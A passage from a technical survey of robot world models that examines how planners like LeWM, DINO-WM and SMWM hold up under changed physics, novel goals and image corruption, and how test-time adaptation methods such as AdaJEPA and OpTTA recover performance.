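Changing gravity, weight or friction can change the right prediction without changing the picture. *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant gravity of (45, 25) along the two axes of the PushT table, so the block slides even when the pusher does nothing, as if the table were tilted. The paper trains both LeWM and its own model on recordings from this version, called PushT-W, then has them plan at two gravity settings not included in training, (90, 0) and (0, 45). The first is about 1.7 times as strong as the training gravity, and the second is slightly weaker and points in a different direction.

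Zhang and colleagues' model, DWM, is LeWM with a different training objective. They distinguish the world effect, the motion that would occur under a zero action, from the action effect, which is the rest of the motion. During training they add a second output to the predictor to capture only the world effect. They shuffle the actions among the examples in a batch and require this output to stay the same for a given history whichever action comes with it. Another penalty requires the rest of the prediction to point in a direction unrelated to this output. They remove the extra output before planning, and the model then works exactly like LeWM.

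| | LeWM | DWM |
|---|---|---|
| Flat table | 94% | close to LeWM |
| Tilted table, training gravity | 32% | 44% |
| Tilted table, two unseen gravities pooled | 30% | 44% |

The new gravities barely lowered performance. The larger drop came earlier, when LeWM fell from 94% on the flat table to 32% on the tilted one, even though it had trained on that tilt. It had similar but smaller drops on the other tasks, from 82% to 60% on a Reacher arm that gravity pulls down, and from 94% to 60% in a TwoRoom where a constant drift pushes the dot.

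Zhang and colleagues blame the training objective, which combines both effects into one target. They also tested whether the recordings contained too little pure sliding by making 30% of the training frames zero-action ones, but success stayed at 30%. Two other causes could contribute. Their recordings of the tilted table come from random actions, whereas the usual PushT recordings come from an expert. Also, an attempt succeeds only if the block matches the goal at the last step of the time limit. A block on a flat table stays where the pusher leaves it, but on a tilted one the pusher has to get the block there at the right moment or hold it in place, so part of the drop may come from the task being harder.

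Whatever the cause, a score of 32% leaves little room to detect harm from a new gravity, as does DINO-WM's 20%. DWM's steady 44% is somewhat better evidence, but Zhang and colleagues pool the two new gravities, so a gain on one could hide a loss on the other. They also report that DWM's predicted action effects point in almost the same direction at the old and new gravities, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991 (1 would mean identical directions). But the model does not receive gravity as an input, so similar histories and actions should give similar outputs anyway. The high similarity shows that the predicted effect of a push is stable, but not that it is correct.

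Gravity may be a mild test because the block slides in every frame and the predictor sees three past frames, so it can pick up how fast things are moving before it plans. A hidden weight does not show in the frames beforehand. Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, had a robot arm push a box forward to a marker, then moved the box's centre of mass to the right by putting a weight inside it, which left its appearance unchanged. The success rate of a latent world model with a frozen DINOv3 encoder fell from 85.3% to 0% in simulation (150 runs) and from 86.7% to 0% on the real robot (30 runs). When they laid a cloth under one half of the track, so that one side of the box dragged more than the other, success on the real robot fell to 3.3% (one run in 30).

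This planner looks at the scene again after every action, so errors cannot build up over a long rollout, but that did not help, presumably because the model kept predicting the motion of an evenly weighted box. A diffusion policy, which imitates demonstrations and predicts no outcomes, also fell from 96% to 0%, so the weakness is not unique to world models. The zeros exaggerate the failure. A run succeeds only if the box stays within about 25 degrees of its starting angle, and a box with off-centre weight turns when the arm pushes it in the usual place. A box that turned by 30 degrees therefore counts as a failure, as does one that spun right round.

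Another approach is to give the model the changed quantity as an input. In *Semigroup-JEPA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended LeWM to take the strength of gravity as well as the action. In their two-dimensional scenes, where shapes fall and bounce inside a box, gravity during training varied around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. They tested 25 values from −2 to 10, up to twelve standard deviations away. For a falling square, prediction errors over 44 steps were 31% to 48% lower than DINO-WM's. Their model was also the most accurate at 22 of 25 gravity values when predicting the flight of a ball in three dimensions.

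This is extrapolation in the strict sense, and a harder test than DWM's, but it tests a different ability. The model is given the value of gravity, so it doesn't have to infer it from what it sees, only apply the rule it learned to a number outside the training range. Liu and colleagues also didn't plan with the model, because their control tasks require a robot to catch or hit a moving ball, and a goal image would reveal where the ball is going. They instead trained separate diffusion policies on the model's latent states, and these succeeded up to 2.5 times as often as policies trained on DINO-WM's latent states. Good features for a policy don't guarantee that a planner could search the same model successfully.

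The problem is harder when the model must work out the hidden value itself. *PhysiCalWorld* (October 2026) varied the centre of mass in PushT, the joint damping in Reacher, and the mass, friction and air drag of a sliding puck together, and let the model infer the physics from a few exploratory actions.

### Scoring the worst cases

All these success rates are averages over episodes, and an average can be high even when a model fails badly in a few kinds of scene. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, scored the worst cases instead. In their randomly varied environments, walking and hopping robots get terrain of different steepness, and a robot that tidies up blocks gets rooms of different sizes with different numbers and colours of blocks. They ran each policy on 100 random environments and reported the average of its ten worst runs.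 They judged the world model similarly, by its image prediction error on the worst 10% of trajectories.

They chose this measure because of a result about regret, the gap between the return of the best possible policy and that of the policy which looks best inside the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount γ makes later rewards count less. Let ε be the model's largest average one-step error in any environment, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 while an exploring agent seeks out its mistakes. Then for every task and every environment

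regret ≤ 4γ / (1 − γ)² × ε

The limit on regret depends on the environment with the largest error, so extra data should go where the model is worst. The formula gives a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.9 it multiplies the error by 360, so an error of 0.01 allows a regret of 3.6 when the highest possible return is 10. An error of 0.03 allows a regret of more than 10, which makes the limit uninformative. The proof also assumes that the encoder captures everything that matters, so it covers only errors in the predictor.

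Rigter and colleagues used the idea to choose training environments. Their method, WAKER, trains several predictors, uses their disagreement to estimate the error, and collects more data in the environments where they disagree most. On one block-sorting task, the ten worst runs averaged 0.894 with WAKER and 0.665 with training environments sampled uniformly at random. The researchers also tested environments outside the training range: steeper terrain, stairs, and rooms with one more block than any in training. In the extra-block test with a car-like robot, WAKER scored 0.767 and uniform sampling scored 0.598.

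In one of their comparisons, a model trained only on the most complex environment did well on a harder test but very badly in some easier rooms. It scored 0.676 with the extra block, better than uniform sampling, but its ten worst runs on the ordinary range of rooms averaged 0.041 on the sorting task.

The goal-reaching tests of 2026 go further than WAKER in isolating single changes, but they don't use its worst-case score, the average of the worst tenth of results. That score would need adapting, because Rigter and colleagues had graded returns, whereas a goal-reaching episode either succeeds or fails. If at least a tenth of the episodes fail, the average of the worst tenth is zero.

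A closer equivalent would be the lowest success rate over all the altered scenes. In the May factor table, that is 6% for LeWM and PLDM, both with a recoloured canvas, and 4% for DINO-WM. But picking the lowest of many noisy scores makes a model look worse than it is. If a model's true success rate were 15% in all thirteen altered scenes, the lowest of thirteen scores from 50 episodes each would average about 7%. Measuring the worst case properly would require finding the worst scene and then testing it again with fresh episodes.

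## Testing new goals with familiar states and actions

A test can also keep the scene the same and change only the agent's task. The AnyGoal benchmark from Nam and colleagues does this and measures how much worse a model performs when it must make predictions for combinations of positions and actions that are rare in the recordings.

### Four tasks and eight new goals

AnyGoal's four base tasks are TwoRoom, PushT, Cube and Insert-Peg. In Insert-Peg, a jointed arm carries a peg to a slot in a box and pushes it in. Each base task has one variant that the agent can solve by moving through free space, and all except TwoRoom also have one or two variants that require handling an object.

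| Base task | Free-space variant | Contact-rich variants |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | TR-Route: follow a triangular route instead of heading for the door | none |
| PushT | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: lay the block across the painted T, turned the opposite way, so that they form a plus sign. Anti-goal: push the block away from its usual target into a corner |
| Insert-Peg | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere |
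| Cube | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper, leaving the cube alone | Cube-Diagonal: grasp the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces |

The models train only on recordings of the base tasks, and the 400 recorded episodes of each variant are used only for testing. Five of the models work from images: LeWM, DINO-WM, the Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM), DriftWorld and IRASim. SMWM shares LeWM's encoder and predictor design but prevents collapse by requiring a second network to recover the action from successive latent states. DriftWorld and IRASim generate images of the future, and their planner compares the generated image with the goal image pixel by pixel.

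All five use the same CEM planner, with 300 candidates and 30 rounds. As in the stable-worldmodel tests, the start and goal come from the same recording, in this case one of the variant. The planner receives the goal as an image, not as an instruction such as "avoid the block". In Avoid-T, that image shows the pusher in a different place and the block where it started.

An attempt succeeds if it meets the criterion at any moment. On PushT, the criterion is the usual 20 pixels and 20 degrees. On Cube, the gripper also has to match the goal, to within 4 centimetres and about 6 degrees, so the Cube scores are not comparable with those from tests that check only the cube.

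### Checking that only the combinations are new

A variant tests recombination only if each of its factors occurs in the training data. Nam and colleagues run three checks on each factor, and a variant must pass all of them.

- Range: at least 99% of the test values lie between the smallest and largest training values on every axis. Angles skip this check, because 359° and 1° are neighbours.
- Mahalanobis distance: this measures how far a value x lies from the training average μ, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the data, Σ. The formula is d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), so a single number three standard deviations from the average has d² = 9. At least 95% of test values must lie within the distance that covers 99% of training values.
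- Kernel density: this is the earlier density test with its 95% threshold. The estimate puts a small bell curve on every training value and adds the curves up.

Each check catches cases that the others miss. If the pusher always moved along a diagonal from (0, 0) to (10, 10), the point (1, 9) is inside the range on both axes, but its Mahalanobis distance is large. If the pusher always circled the block, the centre of the circle has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, and only the density check shows that the pusher never went there.

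All the variants pass, though some only narrowly. The actions in Anti-goal scored 95.4% on the density check, so nearly one in twenty was of a kind rare in the recordings. The checks treat PushT's two-number action as one factor but count each of Insert-Peg's five motor commands separately, so an Insert-Peg test could contain a combination of commands unlike any in training.

Nam and colleagues measure how new the combinations are by applying the density test to one vector that joins the action, the agent's state and the objects' state. The vector has 4 numbers for TwoRoom, 7 for PushT, 18 for Cube and 33 for Insert-Peg.

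The resulting score, the share of test vectors that count as familiar, may make the longer vectors look more novel than they are. Each training point's density includes a contribution from its own bell curve, which a test point lacks. The effect is slight for vectors of four numbers but can be very large for vectors of 33, so even new recordings of the base task might score low. The published procedure does not correct for this. Scoring held-out recordings of the base task would show the size of the bias.

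### Planning success

The table gives planning success in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89.3 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| TR-Route (free) | 80.7 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | 62.0 |
| **PushT** | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 43.3 | 5.3 |
| Avoid-T (free) | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 4.0 |
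| Anti-goal (contact) | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 14.0 | 5.3 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 63.3 | 2.4 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 28.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 | 68.7 | 35.3 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 18.7 | 9.3 |
| **Cube** | 30.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 30.7 | 10.7 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 7.3 | 75.3 | 88.7 | 48.7 | 6.0 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27.3 | 52.0 | 55.3 | 34.7 | 7.3 |

Nearly all these scores are consistent with 150 attempts, or 50 per seed. With that many attempts, two scores near 50% would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. IRASim scored so low on three of the base tasks that its results there reveal little about the variants.

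The other four models all scored lower on Stack-T, Anti-goal and Extract-Peg, often by half or more. Their scores fell much less on Cube-Diagonal, where only SMWM's drop, from 72.7% to 52.0%, is clearly larger than chance would explain. The smaller drops are surprising because Cube-Diagonal is the variant that introduces a new kind of grasp. Perhaps lifting and carrying the cube stay close enough to the recordings for the models to handle.

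The free-space results are mixed. SMWM maintained its success rate on all four variants. DINO-WM did so on three, and improved from 60% to 88.7% on Cube-Hop. The exception was Avoid-T, where LeWM, DINO-WM and DriftWorld all collapsed. Nam and colleagues summarise their results as consistent failure across models, which fits the contact-rich variants better than the free-space ones.

Predictors given the true state solved nearly every attempt at Avoid-T, so a lack of information in the recordings does not explain the collapse. SMWM succeeded from images, perhaps because its training makes the encoder keep whatever the action changes. But SMWM also takes one past frame as input while LeWM takes three, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

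Some goals may also be harder or easier than others for reasons unrelated to novelty. In Cube-Hop, the arm only has to move its gripper, while in Cube it also has to move a cube, and this alone could explain DINO-WM's rise. Stack-T could be harder than PushT even for a model trained on Stack-T. AnyGoal lacks two controls that would settle this: a model trained on the variant's own recordings, and a planner that uses the real simulator.

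### Rollout error

Nam and colleagues also measured the squared error of each model's predictions after 25 simulator steps. The bold rows give the error on the base task, and the other rows give the factor by which it changed.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 0.512 | 0.0008 | 0.233 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| TR-Route | ×0.94 | ×0.19 | ×0.76 | ×0.01 | ×0.82 |
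| **PushT** | 0.167 | 0.230 | 0.486 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| Stack-T | ×5.6 | ×2.3 | ×2.2 | ×2.3 | ×1.4 |
| Anti-goal | ×4.3 | ×2.1 | ×1.9 | ×1.7 | ×1.3 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 0.011 | 0.025 | 1.410 | 0.013 | 0.059 |
| Avoid-Peg | ×10.5 | ×5.5 | ×2.1 | ×2.9 | ×1.1 |
| Extract-Peg | ×4.1 | ×7.4 | ×1.7 | ×2.8 | ×1.2 |
| **Cube** | 0.079 | 0.019 | 0.898 | 0.011 | 0.072 |
| Cube-Hop | ×21.9 | ×103.7 | ×1.8 | ×1.5 | ×1.4 |
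| Cube-Diagonal | ×1.5 | ×11.3 | ×1.1 | ×1.1 | ×0.97 |

The absolute errors can't rank the models, because each model predicts in its own space, such as LeWM's latent states or DriftWorld's pixels.

Even the factor by which a model's error grows doesn't track its planning success closely. On Cube-Hop, SMWM's error grew a hundredfold while its planning success stayed at about 75%. LeWM's error grew by a factor of 22, to about 1.7, and its success fell to 7.3%. If LeWM's latent states follow the standard Gaussian that its training aims for, two unrelated scenes differ by about 2 on this measure, so its predictions there were little better than picking a scene at random.

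Avoid-T episodes are too short to measure error over 25 steps. After five steps, LeWM's error was 1.4 times its base value. DriftWorld's error was lower than on PushT, but its success rate fell from 43.3% to zero. SMWM's error rose the most of the five models, by a factor of 1.6, yet it was the only one that still planned successfully.

Nam and colleagues think a free-space task can tolerate prediction errors because many routes reach the goal, whereas few action sequences work in a contact-rich task. This fits SMWM's results on Cube-Hop but doesn't explain why small errors accompanied such large failures on Avoid-T.

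### Swapping the action while holding the state fixed

Expert recordings allow a model to predict well while ignoring the action, as the example of the goal-seeking expert showed. Nam and colleagues tested LeWM for this by taking a training state s with its recorded action a, replacing a with each of nine substitutes, and measuring how far the model's internal representation φ moved:

S(s) = (1/|A|) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖, summed over the actions a′ in the substitute set A

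In the one-number world where z′ = z + a, suppose the recorded action is +1 and the substitute actions are −1, 0 and +1. The predictions of a model that has learned the rule change by 2, 1 and 0, so S = 1. If a model ignores the action, its predictions don't change and S = 0.

For TwoRoom and PushT, the substitutes form a 3 × 3 grid of moves. Insert-Peg's motor commands do not correspond to simple directions, so Nam and colleagues repeated recorded commands for five steps from one state and chose nine that left the hand at the points of a rough grid. On Cube, they varied only the sideways motion and did not change the gripper command. They averaged the measurement over the outputs of the predictor's layers instead of using its final prediction.

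Sensitivity was lower where the expert nearly always does the same thing. In TwoRoom the expert heads for the passage between the rooms, in PushT it approaches the block, in Insert-Peg it carries the peg towards the slot, and in Cube it moves vertically when the gripper is low.

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a model with low sensitivity can still predict correctly. For example, a dot pressed against a wall stays put under several different actions, and a good model should predict that. High sensitivity doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a prediction can change a lot in the wrong direction.

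Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, avoid this ambiguity by comparing the model's response with the real one. They nudge the action, record the resulting change in the true state, Δ, and the change in the predicted state, Δ̂, and compute

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

A perfect response scores 0 and a model that ignores the action scores 1. A response of the right size in the opposite direction scores 2. Constant errors cancel, so a model that always places the block a centimetre too far left can still score 0.

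Gaggar and colleagues applied this to TD-MPC2 on two Metaworld tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg. They retrained only the model's predictor, using 100,000 interactions from one of three sources: expert recordings, expert recordings with random noise added to the actions, or an even sweep of the workspace. The two predictors trained on expert recordings had similar errors in the predicted state, but the one trained with noise predicted the effect of a changed action about 16% more accurately on the pushing task and about 48% more accurately on the peg task. The even sweep gave the worst results on both measures, which suggests that spreading limited data over the whole workspace leaves too little around the task.

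The measure can only be computed in a simulator, because it requires returning the environment to exactly the same state and trying another action. Gaggar and colleagues leave open how closely the score relates to planning success.

If the training data doesn't show what a second action would have done, the direct remedy is to record it. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) does this with "forks", pairs of outcomes from taking two different actions in the same state. On TwoRoom, PushT and Cube, a predictor trained on ordinary recordings fitted the next state but lost the effect of the action. Adding 1,000 to 2,000 forks to datasets of roughly one to two million steps restored that effect and improved planning.

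*AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective instead of the data. It adds terms that make the action recoverable from the predicted transition, and discards the extra training networks before planning. SMWM takes a similar approach, but *AD-WM* applies the recoverability requirement to the predictor as well as the encoder. *AD-WM* can still only use the variation in the recordings.

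### Thin coverage across 210 tasks

AnyGoal covers a few tasks under controlled conditions. Hansen and Wang looked for the same connection between data and failure on a much larger scale. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 65,600 recordings, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks, ten of which they kept out of pretraining. The recordings mix expert behaviour with random actions, noisy or reversed expert actions, and human play. They are spread very unevenly across tasks, with the 20 largest tasks supplying 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%.

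Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for video output that looks plausible but has come loose from reality. They distinguish three kinds:

- Perceptual hallucination starts in the encoder and decoder, before any prediction. Given an unseen maze, the model may draw the agent and goal correctly but with the walls of a maze from training.
- Action-marginalised hallucination is the action-ignoring failure described earlier. Hansen and Wang count a task as affected if shuffling the actions raises the prediction error by less than 10%.
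- Scene-diverging hallucination appears in longer rollouts, as when a ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point. The test is whether the rollout matches the real video no better than repeating the last frame would.

They then built three warning signals that need no labels. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes it again and measures the difference. The second tracks how much the prediction fluctuates during generation, and the third compares predictions from different random seeds. They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes otherwise look uncertain. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, so higher signals tended to accompany worse rollouts.

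The next table gives each signal's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing case above a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal | Ignores the action | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Decode and re-encode | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Wavering during generation | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Disagreement between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
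| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage, but the strongest signals in the table measure the model's uncertainty. The two signals that come closest to measuring coverage do worse, and the number of frames is barely better than chance. Frame counts are a crude measure, since a thousand nearly identical frames cover less than a hundred varied ones. Still, the table shows that hallucination can be detected, but it is weaker evidence that poor coverage causes it. For diverging scenes, motion alone does almost as well as the best signal.

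Coverage may predict failure better when combined with model error. Kim and colleagues compute a score from both and use it to choose which planning decisions to trust. On a simulated tabletop pushing task, the average regret was 0.06 for trusted decisions and 0.38 for the rest.

A warning signal can also miss the kind of failure that AnyGoal targets. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) divides hallucinations in DINO-WM into states that no action could reach and states that some action could reach, but not the one taken. Its detector learns from real transitions which next states are possible. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.80 in two navigation environments, but it can't flag the second kind of hallucination because it doesn't take the action into account.

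### What more varied data changed

Changing the data and observing the effect gives better evidence for the coverage explanation. Hansen and Wang first continued training on the same recordings but sampled tasks equally instead of frames, so small tasks came up more often. On held-out recordings, the action-shuffle ratio (the error with shuffled actions divided by the error with the right ones) rose by 0.29. Rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels. When they rebalanced the data only for the encoder and kept training the predictor on the old mixture, the ratio rose by just 0.02, so the gain came from the rebalancing, not the extra training.

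They then used different policies to collect 50 recordings for each of the ten tasks kept out of pretraining, and fine-tuned the model on each collection. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and a random policy gets 0.118.

| Added recordings | Rollout gain over a frozen frame (dB) | Action-shuffle ratio | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
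| Random actions | +2.7 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| Guided by the first warning signal | +3.0 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Every collection greatly improved the rollouts, mostly by improving the model's perception. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the predictor on the random-action recordings, the rollouts stayed at −11.3 decibels because the encoder and decoder still could not represent the new scenes. These tasks therefore test unfamiliar images before they test unfamiliar combinations of state and action.

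Adding recordings of random actions or no actions produced better rollout videos but lower planning scores than adding no data. Expert recordings did as well as human play in planning, although human play made the model more sensitive to actions. Hansen and Wang suggest that planning visits only a narrow part of the state space, and that expert recordings cover this part well. The planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and tries only 32 candidates in each of three rounds, so expert data may have improved the starting plan as much as the world model. The scores come from three episodes per task, so the difference between 0.325 and 0.362 could easily be due to chance.

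Bateman and colleagues ran a test closer to AnyGoal's Anti-goal. They trained video models on PushT and tested them on rollouts of a policy that pushes the block away from its usual target. They scored the models by the share of an object's true pixels drawn in the right place after 33 steps.

| Training data | Pusher | Block |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 30% | 19% |
| The same, plus 500 collected to vary the effects of actions | 38% | 20% |
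| 300,000 expert episodes | 33% | 28% |
| 3,000 episodes that include recovery from mistakes | 40% | 28% |

The 500 targeted episodes helped the model follow the pusher but hardly improved its prediction of the block. This is similar to the difference between free space and contact in AnyGoal, since the pusher's motion is the easy part to recombine. With the recovery episodes, the model predicted the block as well as it did with a hundred times as many expert episodes, probably because recovering from a mistake means pushing the block from places and in directions that a flawless expert never needs.

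## Letting the model adapt during the test

Every action an agent takes during a test produces data, because the next camera image shows whether the model predicted the effect correctly. In nearly all the tests so far, the model's weights stayed frozen, so its score measured what it had learned from the recordings. In an adaptive test, the model may learn from the transitions it observes, so its score also depends on how fast it learns and how many chances it gets.

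A frozen test shows whether training produced a dynamics model that generalises, while an adaptive test shows whether the agent can recover from a change. A model that generalises badly may still do well on the adaptive test. The two scores are comparable only if the frozen model gets the same starts, goals, planner and number of replans. A report should also give the number of updates, when the model resets, any extra interaction with the environment, and the adapted model's score when nothing has changed.

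The severity of the change also affects how much adaptation can help. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the damping in PointMaze by 20, the frozen model still solved 76% of episodes, which left little room for improvement. In *Sandwich-Residuals*, Soni, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) multiplied it by 50, and the frozen model solved 46.4%.

### Learning from prediction errors

AdaJEPA, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds an update to ordinary model predictive control:

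1. Plan, then execute only the first predictor step of the plan.
2. Encode the new image and store the transition in a buffer that holds the five most recent ones.
3. Take one gradient step that reduces the prediction error on the buffer, changing only the last layers of the encoder and predictor.
4. Replan with the updated model, up to 20 or 30 times. Restore the original weights before the next episode.

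The update needs no rewards or labels, because the new image supplies the right answer.

Suppose the invented arm's predictor has one adjustable number, w, and adds w times the commanded move to the hand's position. After training, w is 1. The planner executes candidate B's first move, 2, and the motor stalls. The squared error is 4, its gradient with respect to w is 8, and a learning rate of 0.05 lowers w to 0.6. This update reduces the model's error for a command of 2 but introduces an error for a command of 1, which it used to predict exactly. To cover the distance of 3 in two equal moves, the planner now commands 2.5 each time, and the motor stalls again. Further updates could bring the prediction error close to zero without the agent ever trying the smaller moves that would work.

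The updates often help. They nearly doubled success on Wang and colleagues' three unseen block shapes. But they also help on familiar shapes. When a model was trained on 16,000 trajectories of a single shape, the updates raised its success rate from 44% to 77% on that shape and from 29% to 46% on the others. The gain was larger on the familiar shape, so the gain on a new shape doesn't measure how much the new shape reduced success.

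### Learning towards the goal

OpTTA, which Mete, Kalathil and Kumar present in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, is meant to prevent the trap that caught the invented arm. It adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_pred + α_k L_plan

L_pred is AdaJEPA's prediction error, and L_plan is the average goal cost of the 200 candidates from CEM's last round. The actions stay fixed, and the gradient changes the predictor's weights so that those candidates appear to end closer to the goal. In part, this biases the model in favor of its own plans. The idea comes from adaptive control in the 1980s. An agent that acts on an optimistic model either reaches the goal or obtains a transition that corrects the model.

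The weight α_k keeps the two terms in proportion:

α_k = ρ √(k/K) × ‖∇L_pred‖ / ‖∇L_plan‖

Here k is the current replan, K is the maximum number of replans, 30, and ρ is 1. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The optimism gradient starts at zero and is about 0.7 times as large as the prediction gradient halfway through the episode. On darkened PushT images, OpTTA reached 76.0% and AdaJEPA 44.7%. Reversing the sign of the planning term, which makes the model pessimistic, gave 32.7%.

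The comparison covers LeWM, DINO-WM and a temporal-straightening model (TS), whose training encourages latent states to move along straighter paths. The seven image corruptions are blur, speckle noise, darkening, gamma, hue, contrast and translation. Every method uses the same CEM planner and 30 replans, with one update per replan and a reset after each episode.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar chose the corruption levels for each model by looking only at its frozen version, so they could not favour levels at which OpTTA did well. The levels therefore differ between models, and the table can't be used to rank them. For example, LeWM and TS are tested on hue shifts of 10 to 40, and DINO-WM on one of 180. The table gives final success in percent. "P" means that only the predictor adapts, and "P+E" that the encoder adapts too.

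| Test | Frozen | AdaJEPA, P | AdaJEPA, P+E | OpTTA, P | OpTTA, P+E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM PushT, no change | 80.0 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| TS PushT, no change | 68.4 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 91.6 | 90.8 |
| LeWM PushT, corrupted images | 58.5 | 62.4 | 63.5 | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| LeWM Reacher, corrupted images | 52.8 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| LeWM TwoRoom, corrupted images | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.1 | 57.2 | 58.4 |
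| TS PushT, corrupted images | 47.8 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| DINO-WM PushT, corrupted images | 45.3 | 57.1 | – | 58.8 | – |
| TS PushT, new colours | 38.1 | 40.8 | 44.5 | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| TS, unseen block shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| TS maze, new mass or damping | 85.6 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 | 88.2 |

When only the predictor adapted, OpTTA gained an average of 13.5 points over the frozen model across the changed settings, and AdaJEPA gained 6.9. When the encoder adapted too, OpTTA again gained 13.5 points and AdaJEPA gained 7.5. OpTTA also outperformed AdaJEPA under all seven corruptions when the TS model used a gradient planner instead of CEM, with 20 replans.

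In the first two rows, corrupted images lowered the frozen LeWM's success rate on PushT by 21.5 points, from 80.0% to 58.5%, and the OpTTA version's by 23.5 points, from 92.0% to 68.5%. Adaptation made the model better at PushT, but no more robust to corruption. Adaptation more clearly repaired the damage from corruption on Reacher, where the frozen model already solved 98.4% of unaltered episodes and OpTTA added 18 points under corruption. On TwoRoom, both methods did slightly worse than the frozen model, with and without corruption, and nobody has explained why.

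### What a repair says about the fault

The P and P+E columns don't establish which component failed, because adapting the predictor alone can restore success even when the fault is in the encoder. In the arm example, suppose a new camera makes the encoder output every hand position at twice its value. The arm hasn't changed, so the fault lies in the encoder. But a move of 1 now shifts the latent state by 2, so a predictor that learns to add twice the move will be exactly right. Planning works again because the encoder doubles the goal too. Conversely, if the motor starts moving the hand twice as far per command, an encoder that learns to halve every position makes the old predictor correct.

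Something like this seems to happen in real models. In PushT, a red pusher, like a red block, can hurt performance only through the encoder. Yet OpTTA raised the TS model's success rate from 53.6% to 85.6% by adapting only the predictor, and adapting the encoder as well raised it to only 87.6%. Under image corruption, OpTTA's results are nearly identical whether it adapts the predictor alone or both the predictor and the encoder.

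Wang and colleagues did find that the choice of component to adapt sometimes mattered. Adapting the predictor alone worked as well as adapting both parts for new block shapes, but less well for visual changes and new maze layouts. They conclude that the mismatch in the latter cases enters through the encoder. This is plausible, and AdaJEPA's extra gain from adapting the encoder on recoloured scenes (6.4 points instead of 2.7) supports it. But the "encoder" update changes only a final projection layer. In the TS model, that layer's learning rate is a fiftieth of the predictor's, and OpTTA's planning term does not update it. A small difference between the columns may only mean that the encoder barely changed.

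Soni and colleagues show that a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify which part of a model failed. They froze both the encoder and the predictor, and trained only small corrections to the predictor's inputs and outputs, about 100,000 parameters in total. Across 21 conditions, this achieved 95% of the success rate of the best AdaJEPA variant. In the maze with 50 times the damping, it succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 59.2% for that variant.

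When adaptation fails, the cause is also unclear. With a red block, the frozen TS model solved 16.0% of episodes and OpTTA solved 18.0%, or 15.6% when it also adapted the encoder. The encoder's early layers may have already lost the difference between the movable T and the painted one. Alternatively, an agent that can't find the block may rarely push it, and so collect no useful transitions.

### Keeping what earlier episodes taught

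Resetting the model after every episode makes sense if each episode might bring a new change, but it discards useful experience if the change is permanent, such as a worn-out motor. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) kept LeWM in one changed environment for 500 episodes and let updates to its predictor accumulate. It did this for eight changes in dynamics, such as rotating every PushT command by 90 degrees, and tested the model on 100 separate episodes after every 50 episodes of adaptation. A network trained beforehand to estimate task progress replaced the goal image.

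On a scale from 0 to 1, the frozen model averaged 0.267 over the whole run, AdaJEPA 0.297 and the accumulating model 0.571. With equal numbers of updates, keeping them gave 0.637 and resetting them gave 0.273. Unlike OpTTA's gains, the accumulating model's gains depended on the change in dynamics. When Zhang and colleagues left the dynamics alone, 500 episodes of further training moved the average from 0.679 to 0.676. They did not test whether the adapted model still worked under the original dynamics.

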